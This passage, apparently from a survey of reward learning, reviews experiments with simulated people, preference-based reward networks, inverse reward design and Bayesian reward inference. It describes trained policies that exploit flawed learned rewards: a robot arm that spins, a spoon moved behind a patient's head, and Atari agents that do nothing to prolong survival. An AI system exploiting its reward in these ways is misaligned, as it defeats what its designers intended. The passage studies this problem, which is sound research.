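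A small enough average error guarantees low regret. If every response has a probability of at least p in the training data, the regret of the policy that maximises the learned score is at most the average error divided by p. This is because the policy chooses a worse response over the best one only if the model's errors on the two add up to at least the gap between their true rewards, and each error counts towards the average with weight p or more. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so p is at most about 10^−470, and no achievable average error is small enough for the guarantee to be useful.

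The usual KL penalty helps, but how much depends on its weight τ. The policy that maximises the score minus the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/τ). If the bad response also starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, then with τ = 1 the trained policy produces it 69% of the time, and the average true reward is −6.9. With τ = 2, these figures are 1.5% and −0.15. The stronger penalty would suppress a rare response that really was excellent just as much.

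When a robot or other system acts over many steps, some environments can turn a small error in the learned reward into a large loss in performance. Hong and colleagues give this as their reason for bounding the error in the reward's parameters rather than the performance of the resulting policy. They can't bound the loss in performance without knowing the environment in which the system will operate.

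An explicit model with a few features can less easily be wrong about a single rare response, because the same weights also determine the scores of common responses. In the bad-response example, a network could raise one response's score by 20 without changing the others. A weighted sum of quality and length could do this only if the response had very unusual features, like the long, bad response in the quality-and-length example.

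Experiments show the gap with learned rewards. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues reused learned reward models to train new policies from scratch, in both small tabular problems and continuous control. They found that a reward that had worked for the policy trained alongside it could fail for a new one, which they call a relearning failure. A new policy starts out behaving almost at random and may encounter situations that the first policy had long since stopped visiting, or never visited.

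## Experiments with simulated people: assuming a model of behaviour or learning one

The theorems show how badly a wrong model of a person can mislead a system, but not how badly it usually does. Measuring that requires knowing the true reward, which nobody knows for a real person. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem, because the experimenter would have to assume which biases distort the answers and wouldn't notice if the assumption was wrong. Experimenters also can't choose which biases their volunteers have.

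A simulated person avoids both difficulties. The researcher picks a reward, writes a program that pursues it with a chosen bias, and hides the reward from the learning system. The researcher then scores the system by how much of the true reward it can earn by pursuing the reward it inferred.

The drawback is that simulations include only biases that someone has already turned into a formula, usually one at a time and in a very small environment. A simulation can show that a method fails when people have a certain bias, but not that people actually have it, or that a method that handles every bias on the researcher's list would also handle one that isn't on it.

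### Learning how the person plans

If any assumed planner is likely to be wrong, one alternative is to learn the planner from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in random 14 × 14 gridworlds, each with walls and seven squares that had positive or negative rewards. At each step, the demonstrator moved in one of four directions or stayed put, and moves sometimes slipped sideways.

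The researchers wrote six planners:

- an optimal one
- a naive hyperbolic discounter, which sets off for a large reward but gives in to a small one on the way
- a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, which foresees the temptation and takes a detour around it
- a myopic planner, which considers only nearby rewards
- an overconfident planner, which underestimates the risk of slipping
- an underconfident planner, which overestimates that risk

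Each also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula, which made twelve demonstrators.

Shah and colleagues modelled the demonstrator with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of a planning calculation. The network takes a map and a reward and outputs the probability of each action. They first adjusted the network's weights until its outputs matched the demonstrator's actions in tasks with known rewards. They then froze the weights and adjusted the reward on a new map until the outputs matched what the demonstrator did there.

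This design allows a fair comparison because the same network can either assume a model or learn one. To build in an assumption of optimality or Boltzmann rationality, the researchers trained the network on simulated demonstrators of that type. To have it learn a model instead, they trained it on 7,000 of the actual demonstrator's policies with known rewards, then had it infer the rewards behind another 1,000.

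Another version had no known rewards, so it started from a network trained to be optimal, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The last version did the same without the near-optimal start. The researchers also tried an exact planning calculation in place of the network. The table shows the average share of the attainable reward.

| Planner | Six noiseless demonstrators | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
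|---|---|---|---|
| Network assuming optimality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network assuming Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network learned with no such start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Each assumption did well only when it roughly fitted the demonstrator. The network that assumed optimality scored 8.5% with the Boltzmann demonstrator. The learned planners did about as well as the better of the two assumptions, and sometimes much better. With the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, the planner trained with known rewards scored about 99%, while assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator gave scores of 77% and 75%.

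The version with no near-optimal start failed, as expected from the impossibility result. It scored 2.6% with each of the twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred reward had almost nothing to do with their behaviour. A variant that alternately adjusted the planner and the rewards scored −3.9%.

The version that had scored 2.6% was still the best at predicting behaviour. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and checked how often each method predicted the demonstrator's next action. For the optimal demonstrator, this version was right 72% of the time, compared with 60–64% for the other networks. A planner and a reward learned together can produce the right actions even if the reward means nothing on its own.

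The exact planner, by contrast, predicted only 26% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, not much better than guessing among five, but the reward it inferred earned 98% of the maximum. This may be partly because several actions are often equally good, so a wrong prediction need not mean the inferred reward is wrong. A developer who used predictive accuracy to choose between these methods would have picked the worst one. The experiment demonstrated a problem that Steinhardt and Evans had warned of with an invented example.

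Shah and colleagues are only partly right to conclude in their abstract that learning the planner helps much less than replacing an exact planner with a neural network hurts. The evidence for this comes from the noiseless optimal demonstrator, for which the exact planner scored 98% and the learned ones about 87%. With the Boltzmann demonstrator, the exact planner scored 9%. Over all twelve demonstrators, it scored 18 percentage points lower than the network that learned from known rewards. The exact planner's average for the noisy demonstrators is almost the same as that of the network assuming optimality, so its poor results are probably due to a poor fit to noisy behaviour. The comparison lacks an exact planner with the correct model of each demonstrator, which would show how much is lost by using a network.

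Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, found that much of the loss was avoidable. They trained a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without a planner. On the same gridworld benchmark, the network came close to the maximum with all twelve demonstrators and, for each one, matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards. They conjecture that the older method lost accuracy by first approximating the planner and then working backwards through the approximation.

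In one of the simulated robot-arm tasks, the arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the "demonstrations" were only gestures towards the goal that never touched the object. A policy trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the initial distance to the goal, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true reward. Three imitation methods made no progress.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the inferred reward converges to the mean of the Bayesian posterior. A neural network can therefore learn to do what an explicit model does without anyone specifying a formula for human behaviour. But it outputs only the mean, so it doesn't show how uncertain the reward is.

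The method also needs a lot of information that is hard to get from people. In the main robot experiments, the network trained on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their true rewards. In an experiment with poor demonstrations, training on 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each closed only 2% of the distance on the pick-and-place task. The person must also behave the same way after training as during it. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the policy might go, the inferred reward was sometimes open to reward hacking, a weakness it shares with ordinary reward models.

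### Biases that reveal what the person wants

Because Shah and colleagues' results mix errors in the model of the person with errors made by the network, they don't show how much a perfect model would help. Chan and colleagues removed the network and used exact Bayesian inference in their small worlds. They described each bias as a change to the Bellman update, the step that planning algorithms repeat to work out how valuable each state is:

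$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a) \, [r(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')]$$

Here V(s) is the value of state s, and P is the probability that action a leads to state s′. Replacing the maximum with a Boltzmann-weighted average gives a noisy planner. Distorting P gives an optimist, a pessimist or someone who overestimates their control over events. Passing r through a curve that exaggerates losses gives loss aversion, and lowering γ gives short-sightedness.

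In 20 random worlds with ten states and two actions, the system had to infer which of 64 rewards the simulated person was pursuing. When the system had the correct model of the person, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the person's behaviour was more informative about the reward than a perfectly rational person's.

The reason is that rational behaviour can be the same under many different rewards. If one action is worth 1, 2 or 3 and the other is worth 0, a rational person always picks the first. A Boltzmann person with β = 1 picks it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so an observer can eventually infer its value from how often they pick it. Chan and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that Boltzmann behaviour can identify the reward when rational behaviour provides no information.

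The same effect appeared in a driving simulator. A car had to merge between two others, and four candidate rewards differed in how much the driver cared about keeping to a target speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four. The true reward's posterior probability was about 25% (a geometric average), no better than guessing. For drivers who planned only three steps ahead, it was 50%, because those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake.

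A point estimate also improved. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true reward weights, which is 1 when they are in the same proportions, rose from 0.35 for the seven-step drivers to 0.999 for the three-step ones. Starting the search at the true weights made this test easier, but the result still suggests that the gain came from modelling the driver correctly and didn't depend on keeping a posterior.

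The same biases greatly harmed inference when the system had the wrong model of the person. When it assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 but the person had a different bias, inference could be so poor that ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior would have been better. For instance, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they never consider the large one further off. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the large reward can't be worth much more to them.

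The model didn't have to be perfect, though. A system that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. It also helped to assume a low discount factor when the person was planning only a few steps ahead, or the reverse. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' finding that accuracy declines gradually as the model gets worse. But these imperfect models used the right formula with a wrong number, or a closely related formula. Someone modelling a real person may not have the right type of formula.

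### Fitting the person's reliability

A more modest approach is to keep the Boltzmann model and choose β carefully. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studied this in 10 × 10 gridworlds where each of four tile colours had its own reward. In a calibration phase, the simulated person gave feedback five times on each of four known rewards, and the system found the β that made this feedback most likely. It then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

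When the person really was Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one. The default of β = 1 did much worse if the person was noisier than that. Underestimating β did little harm, because it only makes the system slower to reach a conclusion. Overestimating β did a lot of harm, because the model then treats mistakes as nearly impossible. For example, if the person picks the worse of two options when the true reward gap is 2, a model with β = 1 gives that mistake a probability of 12%. With β = 5, the probability is about 0.005%, so a single mistake almost rules out the true reward.

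A reward network can make up for a wrong β by rescaling its rewards, but Ghosal and colleagues considered only rewards of a fixed overall size, which rules this out. Rescaling also can't correct for a difference in reliability between two sources of feedback, because the same reward gaps apply to both.

Fitting β also helped with some biases that aren't Boltzmann noise. In one test, the simulated person was short-sighted and gave too much weight to the most intense moment of an experience. On a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is as bad as acting at random, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 with the true model of both biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance.

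But fitting β didn't help for people who were too optimistic. Their best-fitting β varied with the reward, so a value found in calibration didn't carry over to the unknown reward. When their optimism was extreme, no Boltzmann model fitted their behaviour well, whichever reward it used.

Reliability also affects which type of feedback a system should ask for. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who made no mistakes and found demonstrations more informative at the start. Ghosal and colleagues found that this holds only for reliable people. When the person is unreliable, a comparison reveals more, even if β is the same for both types of feedback. This is because a person giving a demonstration can choose among many uninformative behaviours, while a well-chosen comparison offers only two options, both informative.

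A small study with seven real users gave similar results. The experimenters told them which reward to pursue and made the demonstrations hard by adding time pressure and slippery controls. Fitting β helped with the demonstrations but made no significant difference with the comparisons, which users answered almost perfectly.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) later makes β more specific by using a separate coefficient for each feature of the reward, because people giving a demonstration may attend to some features and neglect others. When the robot then asks for demonstrations that focus on the neglected features, the model uses a separate set of coefficients for those demonstrations. The values still come from tuning on simulated feedback.

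### Options the person never considered

Even with the right β, the assumed choice set can be wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper catches their eye. They don't notice a cheaper packet nearby with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer that they like flashy wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts.

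To see which mistakes about the choice set matter most, the researchers simulated people demonstrating routes across four 20 × 20 gridworlds with lava. Each person picked the best route in their own choice set. Regret is the true reward lost by assuming the wrong choice set instead of the right one, so it is negative when the mistake helps. In the table, "best route" means the best one across the real and assumed choice sets combined.

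| Could the person choose the best route? | Mistake in the assumed choice set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

If the person could choose the best route, the mistakes made almost no difference on average. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the real and assumed choice sets turns one mistake into the other. The median regret was 0 in every row, so most mistakes didn't change the robot's behaviour. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7.

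The disasters occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the assumed set. Suppose someone can only choose between routes that cross 9 or 10 squares of lava, and they take the one with 9. The robot assumes that the available routes crossed 9, 3 and 0 squares. If the robot starts out treating +1 and −1 as equally likely values of a lava square to the person, and β is 1, it concludes with odds of about 8,500 to 1 that they like lava. With the correct choice set, the odds would be 2.7 to 1 that they dislike it.

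Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, because the person's choice is then less likely to look like the worst one available. This can provide little protection. In the lava example, the odds that the person likes lava are still about 2,300 to 1 after the 10-square route is added to the assumed set. Assuming too large a set can also cause errors, as it does in the peanut example.

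In another of the paper's gridworlds, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, though a route that never reached it would have avoided the lava. The robot learned as if the person had considered and rejected that route. This one error led to a regret of 0.67.

Chatbot training mostly avoids this problem, because the developer knows which two answers were on the rater's screen. The rater may still overlook something in one of the answers, just as the shopper overlooked something on the shelf.

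### Reward networks and unreliable teachers

The experiments with explicit models mostly used a few dozen to a thousand candidate rewards. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for testing how neural reward models cope with faulty feedback, using two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. A simulated teacher compares short clips of the robot's behaviour, and a reward network learns from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry loss.

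There are six teachers. The oracle always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. The other five differ from it in one way each:

- The stochastic teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1.
- The mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is.
- The skipping teacher declines to answer when both clips are poor.
- The equal teacher calls close pairs a tie.
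- The myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip, so that a moment ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one.

Lee and colleagues tested an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method and a newer method called PEBBLE, which needs fewer comparisons. Both did fairly well with the oracle, skipping and equal teachers, which never give a wrong answer, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. On the four-legged walking task, the skipping and equal teachers were more useful than the oracle.

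The result for the stochastic teacher is surprising, because this teacher behaves exactly as the loss function assumes. The network learned better from the oracle, which doesn't fit that assumption because its β is infinite. A correct model of the person is therefore not enough if the answers are noisy and limited in number. Chan and colleagues found that noise could help, but their system had only 64 rewards to choose from. A network has to choose among far more, and here it rarely sees the same pair twice, so it probably can't average out the errors as well.

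The mistaken teacher does break the model's assumptions. If someone prefers the better of two clips 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies a reward gap of 2.2 between them. If clip A is better than B and B is better than C, the answers imply a gap of 2.2 for each pair, so the gap between A and C should be 4.4. But the teacher also prefers A to C 90% of the time, which implies a gap of 2.2, so no set of rewards fits all three comparisons.

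Christiano and colleagues had dealt with such errors by assuming that raters sometimes answer at random. Lee and colleagues tried a closely related fix, label smoothing, which trains the network to give the teacher's choice a 95% probability of being right instead of 100%. It brought only a marginal gain with the mistaken teacher on a walking task. Lee and colleagues suggest that modelling the teacher's irrationality more closely might help, but they didn't give the networks any information about it. The simulated teachers have become a common test for later methods, such as *RIME* (2024), which is designed for noisy preferences.

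*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed model of the person when training reward models for language models. Its questions are designed to trigger known biases. In one, people read that Linda studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Most then judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist activist than that she is a bank teller, although the combination cannot be more probable. The simulated annotators normally prefer the biased answer in three out of four comparisons.

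A separate language model estimates the probability D that the preferred answer reflects a bias, and each comparison then gets its own β:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-k \, (t - D))}$$

β is one half when D equals the threshold t, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, a comparison with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. A comparison with a β near zero has almost no effect on the network. Language models trained with this method chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the usual way, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks.

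This shows that a reward network can use an explicit model of human error without computing a posterior. But the improvement depends on information the annotators didn't provide. Horter and colleagues corrected the judge using 20 labelled examples of each bias, and chose k and t according to how well the trained model separated correct answers from biased ones. That works for questions of probability because they have correct answers. For a question of taste or values, somebody would first have to decide which preferences count as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this kind of normative assumption can't be inferred from behaviour.

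## Robot-control experiments on misleading features and unfamiliar situations

In most of the experiments with simulated people, the system inferred the wrong reward because it had the wrong model of the person. A reward network can also learn the wrong reward when every answer it learns from is correct. If the large box is red and the small one is blue in every training comparison, the network can predict all the answers from colour instead of size, and no comparison in the data would reveal the mistake. In robot simulators, researchers can watch what a policy does when it maximises such a reward.

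### Accurate reward models that produce bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three main tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, the robot arm scratches a spot on the patient's arm.

The researchers replaced anywhere from none to all of a good policy's actions with random ones, which gave 324 trajectories of varying quality. A program compared every pair, 52,326 in all, and labelled each comparison correctly using the true reward. The researchers trained a small reward network on these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss, then trained one policy on the network's score and another on the true reward.

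| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward network's accuracy on unseen comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of policy trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success of policy trained on true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned reward's score for the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward's score for the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

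The last two rows show that the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the policy that does the job properly in all three tasks. The fault therefore lies in the reward, and the failures can't be explained merely by reinforcement learning being bad at maximising it.

The feeding task shows how this can happen despite the high accuracy. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it. The true reward includes a distance penalty, −|d|. Nearly all the training trajectories approach from the front, where d and |d| are equal, so a network that learns −d fits them almost as well as one that learns −|d|. Both formulas give 0 when the spoon is at the mouth, but when it is 20 cm behind the mouth, the correct formula gives −20 and the learned one gives +20.

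The learned reward model is accurate at the patient's mouth, where a good policy stops. But reinforcement learning searches for the highest score anywhere, including places where the model has no data, and it finds a high-scoring region behind the patient's head. The test comparisons don't reveal the error because they come from the same mixture of good and random behaviour as the training data.

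In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Joint speed was very weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network gave it a small positive weight. If that weight were 0.01 and training speeds stayed below 10, speed could add at most 0.1 to the score during training, which would hardly affect any comparison, but an arm spinning at 500 would gain 5. The same network correctly ranked an arm that folded up without spinning below one that reached the target.

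### What the network sees and what it learns from

Eight of the 13 numbers that the network receives in Reacher, including the joint angles and speeds, have no effect on the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed all eight, the resulting policy was much better, and performance fell almost linearly as they put more of them back. This is a fairly direct test of the range of rewards considered, because the likelihood, the labels and the use of a point estimate all stayed the same.

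Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in Feeding because the misleading input, the spoon's position, is relevant to the task. An explicit model that used a weighted sum of the same coordinates would do no better, since no weighted sum of d can equal −|d|. Including "distance from the mouth" as a feature in the explicit model would avoid the error, but so would giving that feature to the network.

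Itch Scratching provides some evidence for this. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, moves far enough from its last point of contact and does not press too hard. The network received all the quantities needed to determine this, but no policy learned to scratch the itch, even when the researchers added data, enlarged the network or removed irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply once they added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

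Leaving out a relevant input was just as harmful. When the reward network for Feeding didn't receive the food's location, the policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. With all the relevant inputs, it succeeded 97% of the time. The success rate in the main experiment was only 60%, so the outcome seems sensitive to details of the set-up. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without receiving the food's location. A reward model may therefore need information that the policy doesn't.

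To test the effect of label errors, the researchers used several of the faulty teachers from *B-Pref*, including the one that follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. This teacher mislabelled just under 3% of pairs, and the policies became much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out data led to worse policies than models with 98.5%. As in Lee and colleagues' experiments, a network learned less from a teacher that fitted its assumptions exactly than from one that never made a mistake.

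A larger network didn't reliably help. In one test, it reduced the distance between the learned and true rewards from 0.233 to 0.210 on training behaviour, where 0 means equivalent, but increased it from 0.598 to 0.707 on the behaviour that the policies later produced. More training comparisons helped in Feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. In Itch Scratching, success never exceeded 2%.

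HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated animal has to run, was an exception. Its reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the network's inputs. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward was still higher for the bad policy trained on it than for the good policy. With 7,140, it was about equal for the two, and with 52,326 it was correctly higher for the good policy. The policy trained on the learned reward remained poor, but this time the problem was in the reinforcement learning. Large networks can evidently learn the right reward when it is simple and depends on features that are in the inputs.

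Two obvious remedies failed. Penalising the policy for leaving the training distribution, with a second network estimating how unusual its behaviour was, didn't help at any of the four strengths tested. Tien and colleagues suggest that the policy found ways to exploit the second network too. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changed had worked for Christiano and colleagues, but in a preliminary test with 50 rounds of ten new trajectories, test error was again very low and performance was again poor.

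All these reward models were point estimates, so the study doesn't show whether a posterior would have done better on the same inputs. Its results are about the range of rewards and the quality of the labels.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

In inverse reward design, the method behind the two-sensor experiment described earlier, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer kept the hand-written reward because it worked in the training environment. If $\tilde w$ stands for the written weights and $w^*$ for the true ones, the observation model is

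$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}[w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)]\right)$$

Here ξ is the trajectory that the robot takes in the training environment when it maximises the written reward, and φ(ξ) measures how much of each feature the robot encounters. This is Boltzmann rationality again, with possible written rewards as the choice set. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the set of possible true rewards can differ from this choice set, so the designer may care about something that none of the available written rewards includes.

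Suppose the training environment contains only grass, dirt and a target. The lava count is then zero for every trajectory, so the weight on lava has no effect on the formula, and the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. If the written reward has no penalty for lava, a robot that follows it literally can drive over lava freely, whereas inverse reward design leaves the robot uncertain about whether lava is bad.

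As in the quality-and-length example, this uncertainty protects the robot only if it plans cautiously. If the lava weight is equally likely to be −1 or +1, its expected value is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward will still drive over lava to save time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of cells in the test maps were lava. In the easier version, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. The literal robot often drove over lava, while the robot that combined the posterior with worst-case planning avoided it.

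The harder version had no lava indicator, and the robot read 50 numbers from each cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer wanted rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fitted a weighted sum of the 50 numbers to 1,000 examples of these three terrains. Lava readings differ from the others in ways that the training maps don't show how to reward. Many reward functions that fit the evidence therefore penalise lava, so the cautious robot still avoided it.

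The method did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to sort cells into dirt, grass and target, and then defined the reward using the classifier's output. The classifier had to assign every lava cell to one of these categories, and if it chose "target", the robot had an incentive to go there. A posterior over weights doesn't account for errors in computing the features.

Adding a constant to every feature has no effect on a robot that maximises expected reward, but it can change what a cautious robot does if it plans for the worst case. For example, if one option has a value of zero for every feature, its reward is zero under all candidate weights, and the cautious robot will choose it unless the alternative is better under all of them. The researchers therefore had to choose a baseline for measuring rewards. In their tests, the average feature counts from the training environment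 worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

The literal and cautious robots used the same features, so the experiment isolates the effect of inverse reward design better than a comparison with a reward network would. But the two robots differed in both inference and planning rule. Their rewards were also simple and linear, and in the easier version someone had already given them the feature they needed.

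### A posterior over learned features

Computing a posterior normally requires testing thousands of candidate rewards, which is impractical if each test involves retraining a policy. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) presents a faster method for Atari games, called Bayesian REX. It learns from 12 mediocre demonstrations per game, ranked from worst to best, without access to the score.

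First, a network learns to summarise each moment of play with 64 numbers. Its training tasks include predicting the rankings, reconstructing the screen, predicting what comes next and estimating how far apart two moments are. The researchers then freeze the network and treat the reward as a weighted sum of the 64 numbers. A sampling algorithm draws weights from the posterior under the Bradley–Terry model. Because the demonstrations' features no longer change, the algorithm can score each candidate set of weights with a few multiplications. It drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, whereas the older approach took over ten hours to draw one.

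The best comparison is with T-REX, which learns from the same ranked demonstrations but produces a point estimate. Policies trained on the average reward under the posterior did better than T-REX in three of the five games. In Breakout they scored 391 on average and T-REX scored 221, but in Enduro they scored 488 and T-REX scored 587. The width of the posterior can't explain the improvements, because these policies used only its average. The improvements more plausibly came from extra training tasks for the features and differences in how the methods scaled the rewards.

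The posterior's width matters when the posterior is used to check a policy. Brown and colleagues evaluated several policies under every sampled reward and recorded each policy's average score and 5th percentile, which the policy should exceed with 95% probability. One policy did nothing, which in some games keeps the player alive for a very long time. This policy therefore tests for reward hacking if the learned reward increases with survival time.

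| Game | Policy | Average predicted reward | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Competent player | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Competent player | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest | Competent player | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest | Does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

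In all three games, the average favours doing nothing. The 5th percentile provides a clear warning in Beam Rider, a weaker one in Breakout and none in Seaquest, where the posterior assigns high probability to doing nothing being over 30 times better than competent play.

The lengths of the games suggest why. In Seaquest, the competent player survived for about 2,264 steps and the idle one for 99,994, and both earned a learned reward of about 0.025 per step. The learned reward therefore measured little more than survival time. Longer demonstrations had tended to score higher, and the rankings did little to shift the posterior toward rewards that separated survival from success.

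Adding one ranked example of doing nothing fixed this. The average for the idle policy fell from 2,471.6 to −321.7, and the 5th percentile fell to −578.2. However, someone had to suspect the problem before adding the example, because the posterior did not indicate it.

Breakout shows the opposite error. A policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401, far above any demonstration, but the 5th percentile of its predicted return was −370.2, much worse than for a policy that did nothing. None of the demonstrations had reached the upper rows of bricks, so the posterior included rewards that penalized hitting them. A cautious system would have rejected the best policy available, just as a cautious robot would avoid the pot of gold. Adding a ranking of one game played by this policy against one played by the idle policy raised the 5th percentile to 289.1.

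The posterior could also rate the policy trained with it above a better one, as the point estimates did in Tien and colleagues' experiments. Over the first 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, a policy trained on the true score earned 2,135 points and one trained with Bayesian REX earned 649. The posterior still gave the Bayesian REX policy a higher average (68.1 against 36.7) and a higher 5th percentile (38.1 against 19.5).

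Measures of uncertainty that need less computation did no better overall. Dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network, often failed to detect the risk of doing nothing. An ensemble of five reward networks gave useful results in some games, but in Beam Rider it assigned much more risk to the competent player than to a barely trained one.

The results depended heavily on the features. Training the features without the rankings cut scores from over 5,500 to under 200 in Beam Rider and to zero in Enduro. The researchers left the posterior and the sampling algorithm unchanged, so a distribution over weights can't make up for features that miss what matters.

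None of these Atari results isolates the effect of the likelihood, since Bayesian REX, T-REX and the networks in Tien and colleagues' study all use the Bradley–Terry model. Brown and colleagues come closer in small gridworlds with four known features, where they compare a posterior computed from rankings with one that assumes each demonstration is nearly optimal. With ten random demonstrations, the average loss was 0.026 using rankings and 2.791 assuming optimality. With ten optimal demonstrations, it was 0.040 using rankings and 0.018 assuming optimality. The right observation model clearly matters here, although the rankings also supply information that the other method doesn't use.

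A cleaner test of the posterior would give a reward network and a Bayesian method the same inputs and labels, train both with the same degree of caution, and vary only whether the method keeps alternative reward functions. If the Bayesian method instead uses a short list of hand-picked features, it starts with an advantage over a large network because whoever wrote the list has already removed many spurious features.

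### When sources of reward disagree

A second source of evidence might reveal a confident mistake. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A system that learns from what she says and a system that learns from her behaviour infer different rewards, so at least one of their models of Alice is wrong. She may have been trying to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but keep giving in.

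Multiplying the two likelihoods, the usual way of combining feedback, can hide the conflict. Suppose one source estimates a weight at +10, the other estimates it at −10, and both likelihoods assume normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. With a flat prior, the posterior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.71, the same width it would have if the sources agreed perfectly. It is narrower than either likelihood alone and practically rules out both sources' estimates.

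Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a method that becomes less certain when the sources conflict. It simulates a robot that follows one reward part of the time and the other the rest of the time, then finds a single reward that would produce this mixture of behaviour. Repeating this with different proportions gives a distribution over rewards. They prove that, measured by the true reward, a robot following any reward in the distribution does at least as well as one following the worse of the two original rewards. This guarantee is modest because both original rewards could be bad.

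A simulated kitchen shows the trade-off between being useful and being safe. The robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough for either cake or toast, and it can't undo these steps. One source gives cake a reward of 3 and toast 0, the other gives toast 3 and cake 0, and both give pasta 1. A robot using the method makes dough, which keeps cake and toast possible. But if each source is wrong about the food it rates highest, Alice wants pasta and the robot has already used the flour. A broader version of the method considers every combination of the individual weights, so the robot leaves the flour alone, which protects against more mistakes but gets less done.

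The tests covered only this small kitchen, with known features and linear rewards. They examined how to form a distribution when the model of the person is wrong, which the other robot-control experiments mostly do not address.

### Questions that separate causes from correlates

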